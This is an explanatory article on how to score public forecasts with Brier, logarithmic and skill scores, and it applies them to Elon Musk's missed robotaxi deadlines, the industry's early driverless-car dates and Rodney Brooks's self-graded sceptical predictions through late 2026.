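# Forecast track records as evidence: judging public predictors of AI and self-driving cars

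## What must a prediction contain before it can be scored?

A track record is all of a person's dated predictions that have come due, along with their outcomes. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade such records when Brier (1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) and self-driving cars mostly reach the public less formally, through interviews, investor calls and conference talks. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has promised driverless cars by particular years, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, has published years before which he expects certain things not to happen. Many of those dates have now passed, so readers can check how the predictors did and consider how much the results should count when the same people name new dates.

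Most public predictions are hard to check because they lack something a grader needs. Suppose someone said in 2015, "Self-driving cars will be on our roads in about five years." At the end of 2020, a friend of the speaker could call this a hit by pointing to Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, a Swedish trade-press article from etn.se, recounts that Waymo began testing cars with no staff on board in 2017. A critic could call the prediction a miss because no dealer in 2020 sold a car that would drive itself wherever its owner wanted to go. Both would be right about the facts, but they would disagree about which facts the prediction referred to, and its wording doesn't settle that.

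Much of the ambiguity in predictions about self-driving cars comes from the word "self-driving" itself. SAE International advises against the word in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard on the subject, because people use it for cars with no driver present, for cars in which no user is doing the driving, and for cars whose software does any part of the driving. The standard uses six levels instead. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature helps with both, while the driver watches the road and corrects the system. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 needs no such person within set limits, such as one district in good weather, and Level 5 needs none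 anywhere that an ordinary driver could reasonably go. The level belongs to the feature in use at the time, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. A Level 4 car may still receive remote assistance, which the standard defines as information or advice from a distant human to a driverless car that has met a situation it cannot manage, such as an unannounced construction site. The car's own system still does all the steering and braking. If the distant human steers or brakes, that is remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation.

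With these terms the vague sentence can become a usable one:

> By 31 December 2020, at least one company in the United States will sell rides to any adult who asks, on public roads, in cars with no employee on board, for 30 days in a row. Advice from remote staff does not count against the service. The source for scoring is the company's filings with its state regulator. The probability is 60%.

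This is a dated prediction, which describes an event and says that it will or won't happen by a given time. The conditions about paying strangers, empty driver's seats and 30 days form the resolution criterion, the test fixed in advance for deciding whether the event occurred. The probability is optional, but a grader can do far more with it.

The clause on remote staff is there because a grader could not score a criterion that depended on how often those staff step in. When the American senator Ed Markey asked seven companies for that figure, all seven declined to give it, as etn.se reports. It would otherwise be reasonable to define "driverless" as "without human help". Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 vehicles, according to The News' *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 produced more requests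 for help than the system could handle, and cars stood still at intersections, as Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. The scoring problem is more acute for remote driving. Tesla told Markey that its operators may take direct control in rare cases, at up to ten miles an hour, but would not give the number of takeovers, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

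Even a prediction that specifies "no employee on board" can be hard to score. In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver) were running in Austin with no safety monitor on board, but the trade site Electrek reported that staff appeared to be following them in a second car. Such a trip would meet the criterion as worded, though it is doubtful whether it should count. No one can write a criterion that covers every case, so careful forecasters also agree beforehand on who will judge the doubtful ones.

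Forecasts about AI in general have been hard to score for decades. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Forecasting AI Progress* that earlier efforts did badly perhaps because so many tried to predict "machine intelligence" or something equally broad, which nobody knows how to measure. As a counterexample, they cite a chess forecast from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess has a rating scale and a known champion, so it was clear what would count as the forecast coming true.

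### What would refute it?

Public predictions come in several grammatical forms, and the same outcome can refute one and leave another standing.

| Form | Example | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| "By" forecast | Robotaxis will serve ten US cities by the end of 2027. | The year 2027 ends with fewer than ten. |
| No-earlier-than forecast | Robotaxis will not serve ten US cities before 2030. | The tenth city gets them in 2029 or sooner. |
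| Probability | There is a 70% chance of ten cities by the end of 2027. | No single outcome. Many 70% forecasts, of which far more or far fewer than 70% come true, count against the forecaster. |
| Conditional forecast | If Congress passes a national licence in 2027, robotaxis will serve ten cities by the end of 2028. | Congress passes the licence and 2028 ends with fewer than ten. |
| Company promise | We will launch in ten cities by the end of 2027. | Taken as a forecast, the same thing that refutes a "by" forecast. |

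The first two forms are opposites, since "not before 2030" means that the event will not happen by the end of 2029, and a grader can score both on one scale. A speaker can make either kind of forecast with little risk by picking a safe enough date. A sceptic can say "not before" a year in the near future about something nobody is close to building, and an optimist can allow until 2100. A no-earlier-than forecast also leaves open whether the event will ever happen, so a late arrival does not refute it.

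A conditional forecast is void if its condition isn't met, and counts as neither a hit nor a miss. Graders should watch for conditions added afterwards, as when a speaker who said "by 2020" explains in 2021 that he had meant "if the regulators allowed it". Unless the original statement included that condition, the grader should score the forecast without it.

Company promises need the most care because the speaker can influence whether the event happens. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE standard, treats even a developer's description of a feature's level and limits as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. A company can spend more to meet its date, or shrink the product until it fits the wording of the promise. It also has reasons to name an early date that have nothing to do with what its engineers expect, because investors, customers and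 recruits are listening. A missed promise still counts as a miss when judging whether to rely on that company's dates, but it doesn't by itself show whether the speaker ever believed the date.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

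Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability for event i and oᵢ its outcome. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible result, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier himself added up the errors on "rain" and on "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.)

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

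Mean log score = (1/n) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The logarithmic score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better, though some writers drop the minus sign, so lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that two public forecasting sites use different rules: Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

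Under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call such rules "strictly proper". Some simpler rules reward exaggeration instead. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, and is paid, in dollars, whatever probability she gave to the actual outcome. She can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 70%, but 0.70 if she reports 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this example to explain why the choice of rule matters. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she can expect 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.30 if she reports 100% and 0.25 if she reports 50%. In general, a forecaster who believes q and reports p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she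 believes. Under the logarithmic score, where higher is better, she can expect −0.61 if she reports 70% and −0.76 if she reports 90%.

The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about her score and that her forecast does not affect the event. Both assumptions may be false for a chief executive who announces a launch date. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) deals with forecasts that can influence their own outcomes, of which company promises are a common example.

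Suppose five milestones come due in the same year and one happens. Forecaster A gave each a 90% probability, and forecaster B gave each 20%. A's Brier score is (0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/5 = 0.65, and B's is (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²)/5 = 0.16. The table also includes a forecaster C, who gave 60% to the milestone that happened and 10% to each of the others.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Mean log score | Skill score against a 20% base rate |
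|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% for each | 0.65 | −1.86 | −3.06 |
| B: 20% for each | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0 |
| C: 60% for one, 10% for the rest | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.75 |

The log score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. If A had said 99% instead of 90%, his Brier score would have risen from 0.65 to 0.78, while his log score would have fallen from −1.86 to −3.69. If he had said 100%, his log score would have been minus infinity, and no later success could have raised it. The Brier score is bounded, so one wrong forecast cannot outweigh a whole record in this way. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal when judging public figures who often say "certainly".

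### Why B has not shown skill

B beats A by a wide margin, but that doesn't show that B knows anything about the technology. One of the five milestones happened, and B gave each a one-in-five chance. Anyone who knew only how often such milestones are met on time could have made the same forecasts. This frequency is the base rate, and it is the forecast to beat. Unlike B, C distinguished the milestone that happened from the four that did not.

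The skill score puts this into one number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general form:

Skill score = (forecaster's score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A perfect Brier score is 0, so the formula simplifies to 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score). With the base rate as the reference, B gets 1 − 0.16/0.16 = 0. A gets 1 − 0.65/0.16, or about −3, so his forecasts were much worse than forecasting the base rate every time. In Brier's own example, a Weather Bureau forecaster scored 0.19 on the old scale over ten occasions, three of them rainy. Forecasting "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill score was positive, at 0.55.

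Nobody knew beforehand that the rate would be one in five, which counts in B's favour. A rain forecaster can look up the rate in decades of local records, but for milestones in a new technology somebody has to decide which past events are similar enough to count. If the sensible reference in advance had been 50%, it would have scored 0.25 on these five events, and B's skill score would be 0.36. B would then deserve some credit for predicting that most of the milestones would fail, but still none for predicting which. A skill score therefore means little until its author has named the reference and justified it.

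Gneiting and Raftery also warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same events, because a person who sticks to easy questions will look good under any scoring rule. They add that a skill score is generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting probabilities she doesn't believe. For the Brier skill score, this advantage shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate.

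Calibration is different from skill. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. One of the five milestones happened, which matches B's forecast of 20% for each but is far below A's 90%. Five events are too few to establish that B is well calibrated in general, since if each milestone had really had a 40% chance, exactly one would still have happened about a quarter of the time. They are enough to count against A. If each milestone had really had a 90% chance and they were independent, one or none would happen about once in 2,200 tries. Milestones in a single technology tend to fail together, so the true case against A is weaker than that. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that rain followed only half the time when the forecaster had given it a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the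 time when he had given it less than 20%. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones but was too sure of rain, which he could correct by adjusting his scale. A similar adjustment wouldn't help B pick out the milestone that would happen, because B gave all five the same probability.

### When there is only a year

Most public predictors give a year but no probability, so neither score applies directly. Suppose that in 2015 one person predicts that robotaxis will reach a certain city in 2018, another predicts 2030, and the robotaxis arrive in 2024.

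The crudest measure is hit or miss. Suppose one person predicted 2018, another predicted 2030, and the event happened in 2024. If both meant "by" that year, the first was wrong and the second was right. If both meant "not before", the first was right and the second was wrong. A grader must therefore decide which meaning a bare year had, from the speaker's other words if possible, and state that decision. Hit-or-miss scoring also ignores how far off a forecast was. "By 2023" and "by 2016" would both count as misses, although the first was off by one year and the second by eight.

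Measuring the error in years shows how far off each prediction was. Here the two people have equal errors, one six years too early and the other six years too late, which seems fairer than either verdict above. But the full error can't be calculated until the event happens. Until then, an expired "by 2018" has only a minimum error, which grows each year. A grader who averages only over events that have happened therefore leaves out the longest delays, which favors optimists. A six-year error is also worse in a forecast made three years ahead than in one made fifteen years ahead.

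A third way is to compare rivals' forecasts of the same event, so that the difficulty of foreseeing it doesn't affect the comparison. Researchers do this routinely with probabilities. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, took forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015 and subtracted each forecaster's Brier score from the crowd's. The crowd's forecast was the median of the eleven preceding forecasts by other people on the same question. Timing matters as much as the shared question, because a rival who makes a forecast two years later has two more years of evidence. When the predictions are only years, the comparison shows whose date was closer but not whether the winner was any good. Someone who expected robotaxis in 2010 beats someone who expected them in 2005, even though both dates were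 too early.

If a grader supplies the missing probability, that guess determines most of the score. Suppose a speaker predicts something "by 2018" and it doesn't happen. If the grader takes the prediction to mean 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is negative infinity; at 90%, the scores are 0.81 and −2.30. Brier thought that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". That criticism applies when someone is scoring the forecasts as probabilities, but a speaker who gives only a year has stated no probability to score.

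## How have the promised dates for self-driving cars turned out?

Elon Musk usually names a year without a probability, so his forecasts can be judged only by whether they came true and how many years off they were. The earliest Musk forecast in Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a web page that collected such statements from the press, is from October 2014, when he said that in "five or six years" people could get into a Tesla, go to sleep and wake up at their destination. He allowed another two or three years for regulatory approval. Less than a year later, he told a Danish newspaper that fully autonomous Teslas would be ready by 2018. By March 2017, according to Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017), he was promising that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York that year.

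Most of the later statements in the table below come from Hudson Labs (2026), a company that sells research software to investors. Its list gives the venue, deadline and outcome of 151 predictions Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. The target of 500 cars in Austin comes from Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). The date for China comes from *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), published by Teslarati, a news site for Tesla enthusiasts. The promise about half the US population comes from Tesla's July 2025 earnings call. FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, the software Tesla sells to car owners. A plus sign means the event had not happened by early December 2026, so the figure is a minimum.

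| Said | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014, interview | People can sleep in a Tesla until it arrives | October 2020 | FSD still needs an attentive driver | 6+ |
| September 2015, newspaper interview | Fully autonomous Teslas are ready | End of 2018 | First rides with no employee on board in January 2026, in Austin only | 7 |
| By March 2017, press | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No unsupervised trip | 8+ |
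| February 2019, ARK Invest podcast | FSD is "feature-complete" | End of 2019 | FSD is still a Level 2 system | 6+ |
| April 2019, Tesla's Autonomy Day | One million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | None in 2020, about ten in June 2025, fewer than 2,000 in Texas in November 2026 | 5+ |
| April 2020, earnings call | Robotaxis in some markets, if regulators agree | End of 2021 | Austin, June 2025, with monitors in the cars | 3.5 |
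| July 2020, video address to a conference | The basic functions of Level 5 are complete | End of 2020 | FSD is still a Level 2 system | 5+ |
| January 2021, earnings call | FSD is more reliable than a human driver | End of 2021 | Not demonstrated | 4+ |
| July 2025, earnings call | Robotaxis for half the US population, if regulators agree | End of 2025 | One city, with monitors in the cars | 11 months+ |
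| October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Musk cut the target to about 60 in November | Unclear |
| 2025 shareholder meeting | China fully approves FSD | About March 2026 | Still waiting in December 2026 | 8 months+ |

Tesla met none of these dates. Where it has since delivered what was promised, the size of the error depends on what counts as delivery. Musk expected robotaxis in some markets in 2021. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025, with about ten cars and an employee in the front seat of each. Rides without a monitor began in January 2026, but it is doubtful whether they were unsupervised, because staff apparently followed in a second car. Even on 20 August 2026, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, said only that the Austin fleet looked fully autonomous. The error is three and a half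 years if the June 2025 rides count, and more than four and a half if robotaxis arrived only in August 2026.

The forecast about sleeping has come true for passengers in Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, who can now sleep on the way because nobody on board has to watch the road. It has not come true for drivers, who must still supervise FSD in their own cars. Musk was talking about drivers when he repeated the forecast on the 2019 podcast, this time for the end of 2020. In April 2026 he admitted that cars with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer would never drive unsupervised, as Teslarati reports, and many of their owners had paid for FSD in advance.

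The delay in years understates how far off Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was. In late November 2026, almost six years after the deadline, Tesla had 1,841 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles, according to Tesla Mag's *285 Cybercab en un jour*. That is less than 0.2% of the number Musk had promised for 2020, though Tesla also runs cars outside Texas.

Musk said when he made several of the forecasts that they depended on regulators. That condition counts, but it doesn't excuse much here. Hudson Labs points out that Tesla's software still needed a human supervisor in 2020, so the company lacked more than permission. The excuse is a little stronger for 2025. Musk wanted to be operating in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of that year, and Brooks writes that Tesla apparently couldn't get permits for any of them. But in Austin, where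 Tesla could operate, paying passengers were still riding with a monitor in December.

### A wider count of Musk's predictions

A table of famous claims cannot show how often Musk is right, because people repeat the spectacular misses and forget the rest. The Hudson Labs list is broader and also covers factories, deliveries, batteries and prices. Of its first 47 entries, which run from February 2019 to January 2022, 44 can be scored. Two of the other three are not due until the end of the decade, and Tesla never published the production figure needed to check the third.

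| Subject | Predictions that can be scored | Met on time | Met on time or within seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and robotaxis | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 33 | 7 | 17 |

The one forecast about autonomy that came true was Musk's prediction, made eight days ahead, that Tesla would release a limited test version of FSD on 20 October 2020. He was predicting the date of a software release, and the software still needed a driver to watch it.

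The last column shows how much strict scoring obscures the difference between near misses and large ones. In January 2020 Musk said that Tesla would comfortably deliver more than 500,000 cars that year. It delivered 499,550, and Hudson Labs scored the forecast as a miss, just as it did the forecast of a million robotaxis. Deliveries of a new Model S began ten days late, which also counted as a miss. The factory near Berlin opened in March 2022 instead of 2021. Allowing an extra seven months raises the share of correct forecasts outside autonomy from about a fifth to about a half, and overlooking the 450-car shortfall would add one more correct forecast. The extra time doesn't improve the score for forecasts about autonomy.

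Tesla also beat some of Musk's forecasts. Musk said that production of the Model Y would begin by the summer of 2020, and it began in January. He expected deliveries to grow by more than 50% in 2021, and they grew by 87%. In this period, Tesla often missed Musk's dates for things it already knew how to make, but mostly by months.

The list has faults that affect these totals. Hudson Labs uses it to advertise its product and does not explain how it chose the statements. It counts three successive dates that Musk gave for one delayed presentation on batteries as three misses, but it merges his repeated forecast about factories in Berlin and Texas into one entry. It also puts his forecast of a fully autonomous car for $25,000 under affordable vehicles. Moving that forecast to the first group would change the group's score to 1 in 12. These faults don't close the gap between the two groups, but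 they make the list too imprecise to support percentages with decimal places.

Hudson Labs also had to decide what Musk meant by "feature-complete", and it required unsupervised driving. A more generous grader might accept a car that can attempt every part of a journey while its driver watches, and might even accept the October 2020 test version. That version would still be ten months late for Musk's February 2019 forecast, and late for his January 2020 revision, when he said the goal was a couple of months away.

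### What the rest of the industry expected

Early dates like Musk's were common. Rodney Brooks's yearly review of January 2026 reprints a slide from his talks listing twenty forecasts, by executives and others, of when driverless cars would arrive. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true, even late.

Brooks chose the forecasts before anyone knew how they would turn out, so he could not have selected them for having failed. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) explains that he copied them from a web page as it stood on 27 March 2017, leaving out a couple at the end that did not fit on the slide. He counted 21 forecasts then and counts 20 now. He also kept forecasts that companies later withdrew and marked them with arrows, as *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023) describes. Keeping them is right, because forecasters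 could otherwise avoid misses by withdrawing doubtful predictions.

The page he copied was probably the one by Driverless Future. Twenty consecutive entries on it, dated from February 2013 to January 2017, match his totals of twelve due by the end of 2020 and eighteen by the end of 2025. If so, the original selection favoured people who gave the press a date and would have left out an executive who told reporters that nobody knew. A list of dates also can't include an answer like that of Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project. He said in 2016 that self-driving cars might take three years or thirty, and that the answer was "honestly, a bit of both".

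The eighteen forecasts also overlap, so "eighteen out of eighteen" is weaker evidence than it sounds. They come from fourteen organisations, with three from Ford and two each from Audi and Musk, and the forecasters were reading the same news and in some cases buying from the same suppliers. Not all of the forecasts are promises by car makers. One is from the US Secretary of Transportation, and another is a General Motors manager's remark about what most people in the industry thought.

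Brooks's zero also depends on a strict definition of driverless. In October 2020 Waymo opened its service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to the public, with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks refused to count it because remote staff still oversaw the cars. SAE International's definition of Level 4 allows remote advice, so a grader could reasonably disagree with him.

Data from California's regulator now give some indication of how often Waymo's cars get remote help in that state. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per hundred rides, or once every 200 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Brooks had written in January that people believed remote help was given every few miles. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the regulator's figure covers stops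 and may leave out advice given to a moving car.

Suppose "driverless" means that some company carries members of the public on ordinary roads in cars with nobody at the wheel, with remote advice allowed. This definition changes the count for only one kind of forecast among the eighteen entries on the Driverless Future page.

Seven of the eighteen forecasts were about the technology in general. The General Motors manager's forecast that self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020 or sooner becomes a hit. Two forecasts from Ford that such vehicles would reach the market by 2020 also become hits if selling rides counts as reaching the market and the deadline is the end of the year. Daimler chairman Dieter Zetsche was also right that cars able to drive without human intervention could be available by 2025, though "could" made it a weak forecast. The Secretary of Transportation expected driverless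 cars to be in use all over the world by 2025, which only a very lenient grader would accept. A Volkswagen manager who named 2019 was less than a year too early. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, expected large numbers of self-driving cars by 2019, which was wrong on any definition.

The other eleven predictions were about what a particular company would do, and the looser definition barely improves their record. Ford did not have its fleet of cars without steering wheels in 2021. Audi, BMW and Nissan did not sell cars that drove themselves, and nuTonomy, a start-up, did not have driverless taxis in ten cities by 2020. The closest to an exception is Jaguar Land Rover, whose research director said in 2014 that its cars would be fully autonomous within ten years. By 2024 Jaguars were driving themselves around San Francisco and Phoenix, but Waymo had fitted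 them with its own system.

Under the looser test, therefore, four or five of the eighteen forecasts count as correct, rather than none. The test is easier for the general forecasts, because one successful firm anywhere makes all of them true, whereas each company had to keep its own promise. Even so, one might have expected executives to know more about their own products than about other companies' products.

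According to the same page, Google's founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that the company would have driverless cars on the market by 2018. If Waymo's public service of October 2020 counts, he was wrong by just under two years. That is a short delay for this industry, and it was for the firm that came first. Urmson had once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. Later, as head of Aurora, another self-driving company, he spoke of a gradual introduction over 30 to 50 years, as quoted by Brooks.

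### The services in December 2026

Waymo is far ahead in the United States. It was operating in five cities at the end of 2025 and had promised five more for 2026. By 2 September it had reached 14, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo gradually admitted riders from a waiting list. On 14 October, it announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in those cities or San Antonio could now order a ride. A forecast about "launching in a city" could come true either when the first people on the list are admitted or when the service opens to everyone.

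Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week, according to a German news-agency report, Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk* (2026). Hubbard's figures from the California regulator put September's total in that state at 1.53 million, or about 357,000 a week. They also show that rides there fell 3% from the second quarter to the third, and that 48% of the miles Waymo drove had no passenger aboard. The News earlier put the whole fleet at about 3,000 vehicles, and Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that the Texas register alone listed 1,321 in mid-November.

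At the end of 2025, Amazon's Zoox was operating vehicles built without a steering wheel in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Only people who had applied could ride, and the rides were free, so Zoox would have failed any criterion that required paying customers.

Tesla's service has grown quickly since the autumn. Its entries on the Texas register rose from 739 on 9 October to 1,841 on 27 November, made up of 1,107 Cybercabs, which are two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, and 734 Model Ys. Tesla then had far more cars registered in Texas than Waymo. But registration permits a car to operate and does not show that it is carrying anyone. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged 518 of the Cybercabs on the road. The register also does not assign cars to cities, so it cannot be used to determine when Austin got its 500th robotaxi.

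Tesla's robotaxis run around the clock in eight cities, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*, and five of those cities are in Texas. They have carried passengers in Dallas without a safety monitor since April. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) notes that Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, said on the October earnings call that the Cybercab would reach Dallas the next month. It began carrying passengers there on 19 November, as promised, after starting in Austin in September. Tesla claims its robotaxis have driven more than 10 million autonomous miles in total. Waymo drove 33 million miles in California between July and September.

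On 3 December, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell only "a few" Cybercabs that month and more in 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). One reason for the small number is that the car has no steering wheel, so an owner cannot easily move it when it gets stuck. Tesla's staff currently connect to a stuck car and steer it like a radio-controlled toy, Musk said in remarks that CNBC reported and 凤凰网科技's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026) relayed in Chinese. This counts as remote driving rather than remote assistance. Asked why the robotaxis were not in more places, he said Tesla first had to check dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings.

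The law may also slow Tesla down. US rules generally require a brake pedal, but a manufacturer can get an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles. Rhein-Zeitung reports that Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab complies instead of applying for an exemption, and is now in dispute with the federal safety regulator.

Some of the new dates will be easy to score. Tesla's service is due in Miami on 10 December, with Las Vegas and Arizona to follow. Musk had wanted to reach all three by the end of 2025. He also said that the European Union and China would probably approve FSD in December, adding "hopefully".

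The boldest forecast will be much harder to score. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that Musk predicted unsupervised FSD would work worldwide in 2027 and said he would be "shocked" if it did not, though governments might limit where people could use it. Because of that condition, Tesla could say at the end of 2027 that its software worked in a country that had never allowed the public to use it.

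## How have Rodney Brooks's sceptical forecasts turned out?

Rodney Brooks directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He thought most of the dates promised for advances in driverless cars, AI and space travel were far too early, and on 1 January 2018 he published his own in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018). They run to 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until then, and so far he has.

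Brooks labels each date "no earlier than", "by", or "not in my lifetime" (not before 2050). Some entries have both an earliest and a latest year. In the reviews he leaves the original text unchanged, adds comments beside it, and colours each date to show whether he was right, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

One of Brooks's forecast dates has changed since he published it. In 2018 he said that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city would come no earlier than 2022, and he repeated that year in his January 2019 and January 2021 reviews. His tables have listed 2021 since *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022). The change looks like a copying error and didn't affect his verdict, but 2022 is the year to score.

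Brooks judged how hard a technology would be by asking how much of it already existed at scale. Electric cars and reusable rockets were "easy" because engineers had been making most of the parts for decades, while flying cars were hard. He then allowed extra time for people to adopt the technology. He also tried this method on an older case, the switch to a new internet addressing system defined in 1996. He would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried at most about a fifth of traffic. He therefore had some reason to think that even his own dates might be too early.

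In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well", but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. Because he grades his own predictions, they are worth scoring again.

### A second count

The table gives the main entries that have come due, or that events may already have refuted.

| Forecast | Brooks's date | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | Not before 2022 | Waymo opened to the public in Chandler, near Phoenix, in October 2020 | Disputed |
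| Such taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Right |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 | Disputed |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | Not before 2021 | Already true in 2020, by Brooks's account | Wrong, too pessimistic |
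| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, 2023 | Disputed |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from van to hallway | Not before 2025 | None yet | Right |
| People reach orbit on a US rocket again | 2019 to 2021 | SpaceX, May 2020 | Right |
| A second US company does the same | By 2022 | Boeing did not | Wrong, too optimistic |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | Not before 2027 | About one a year to the space station, 2022 to 2025 | Disputed |
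| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Both operators have paused | First year right, second too optimistic |

Twenty "no earlier than" dates across Brooks's three tables will have come due by the end of 2026. Only the forecast about investors has clearly failed. Brooks admitted in January 2021 that he had written it out of frustration, and nobody could check it precisely. Two more forecasts, about the first taxi service and orbital flights, are open to challenge. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he wrote that the orbital forecast had held because most of the passengers on the yearly flights were government astronauts rather than tourists. But his 2018 entry said "paying customer", and the company that arranged the flights was selling them, so a strict grader could call the forecast a miss. Depending on the grader, 17 to 19 of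 the twenty stand.

The "by" dates are a harder test, because a delay can prove them wrong. Seven will have come due by the end of 2026. Three are about critical articles on deep learning and were easy to satisfy, since one had a deadline of 2017, which had already passed when Brooks published it. The other four are about spaceflight and have clear outcomes. He got two right and two wrong, and both times he was wrong he had expected faster progress.

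Brooks hasn't made excuses for those two forecasts. In January 2021 he said optimists couldn't blame the pandemic for their missed dates, because his complaint was that they underestimated surprises. He applied the same rule to himself when Blue Origin stopped its tourist flights this year to concentrate on the Moon, writing that he had been too optimistic.

### Does remote help make a taxi something other than driverless?

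Brooks's most consequential forecast was that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let people choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. His only comment was that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this.

Brooks's forecast looked safe for a while. Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors, suspended its service in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as validated, because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. But Waymo kept operating, and in January 2025 Brooks, by then a regular passenger, conceded that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had described, eight years ahead of his forecast.

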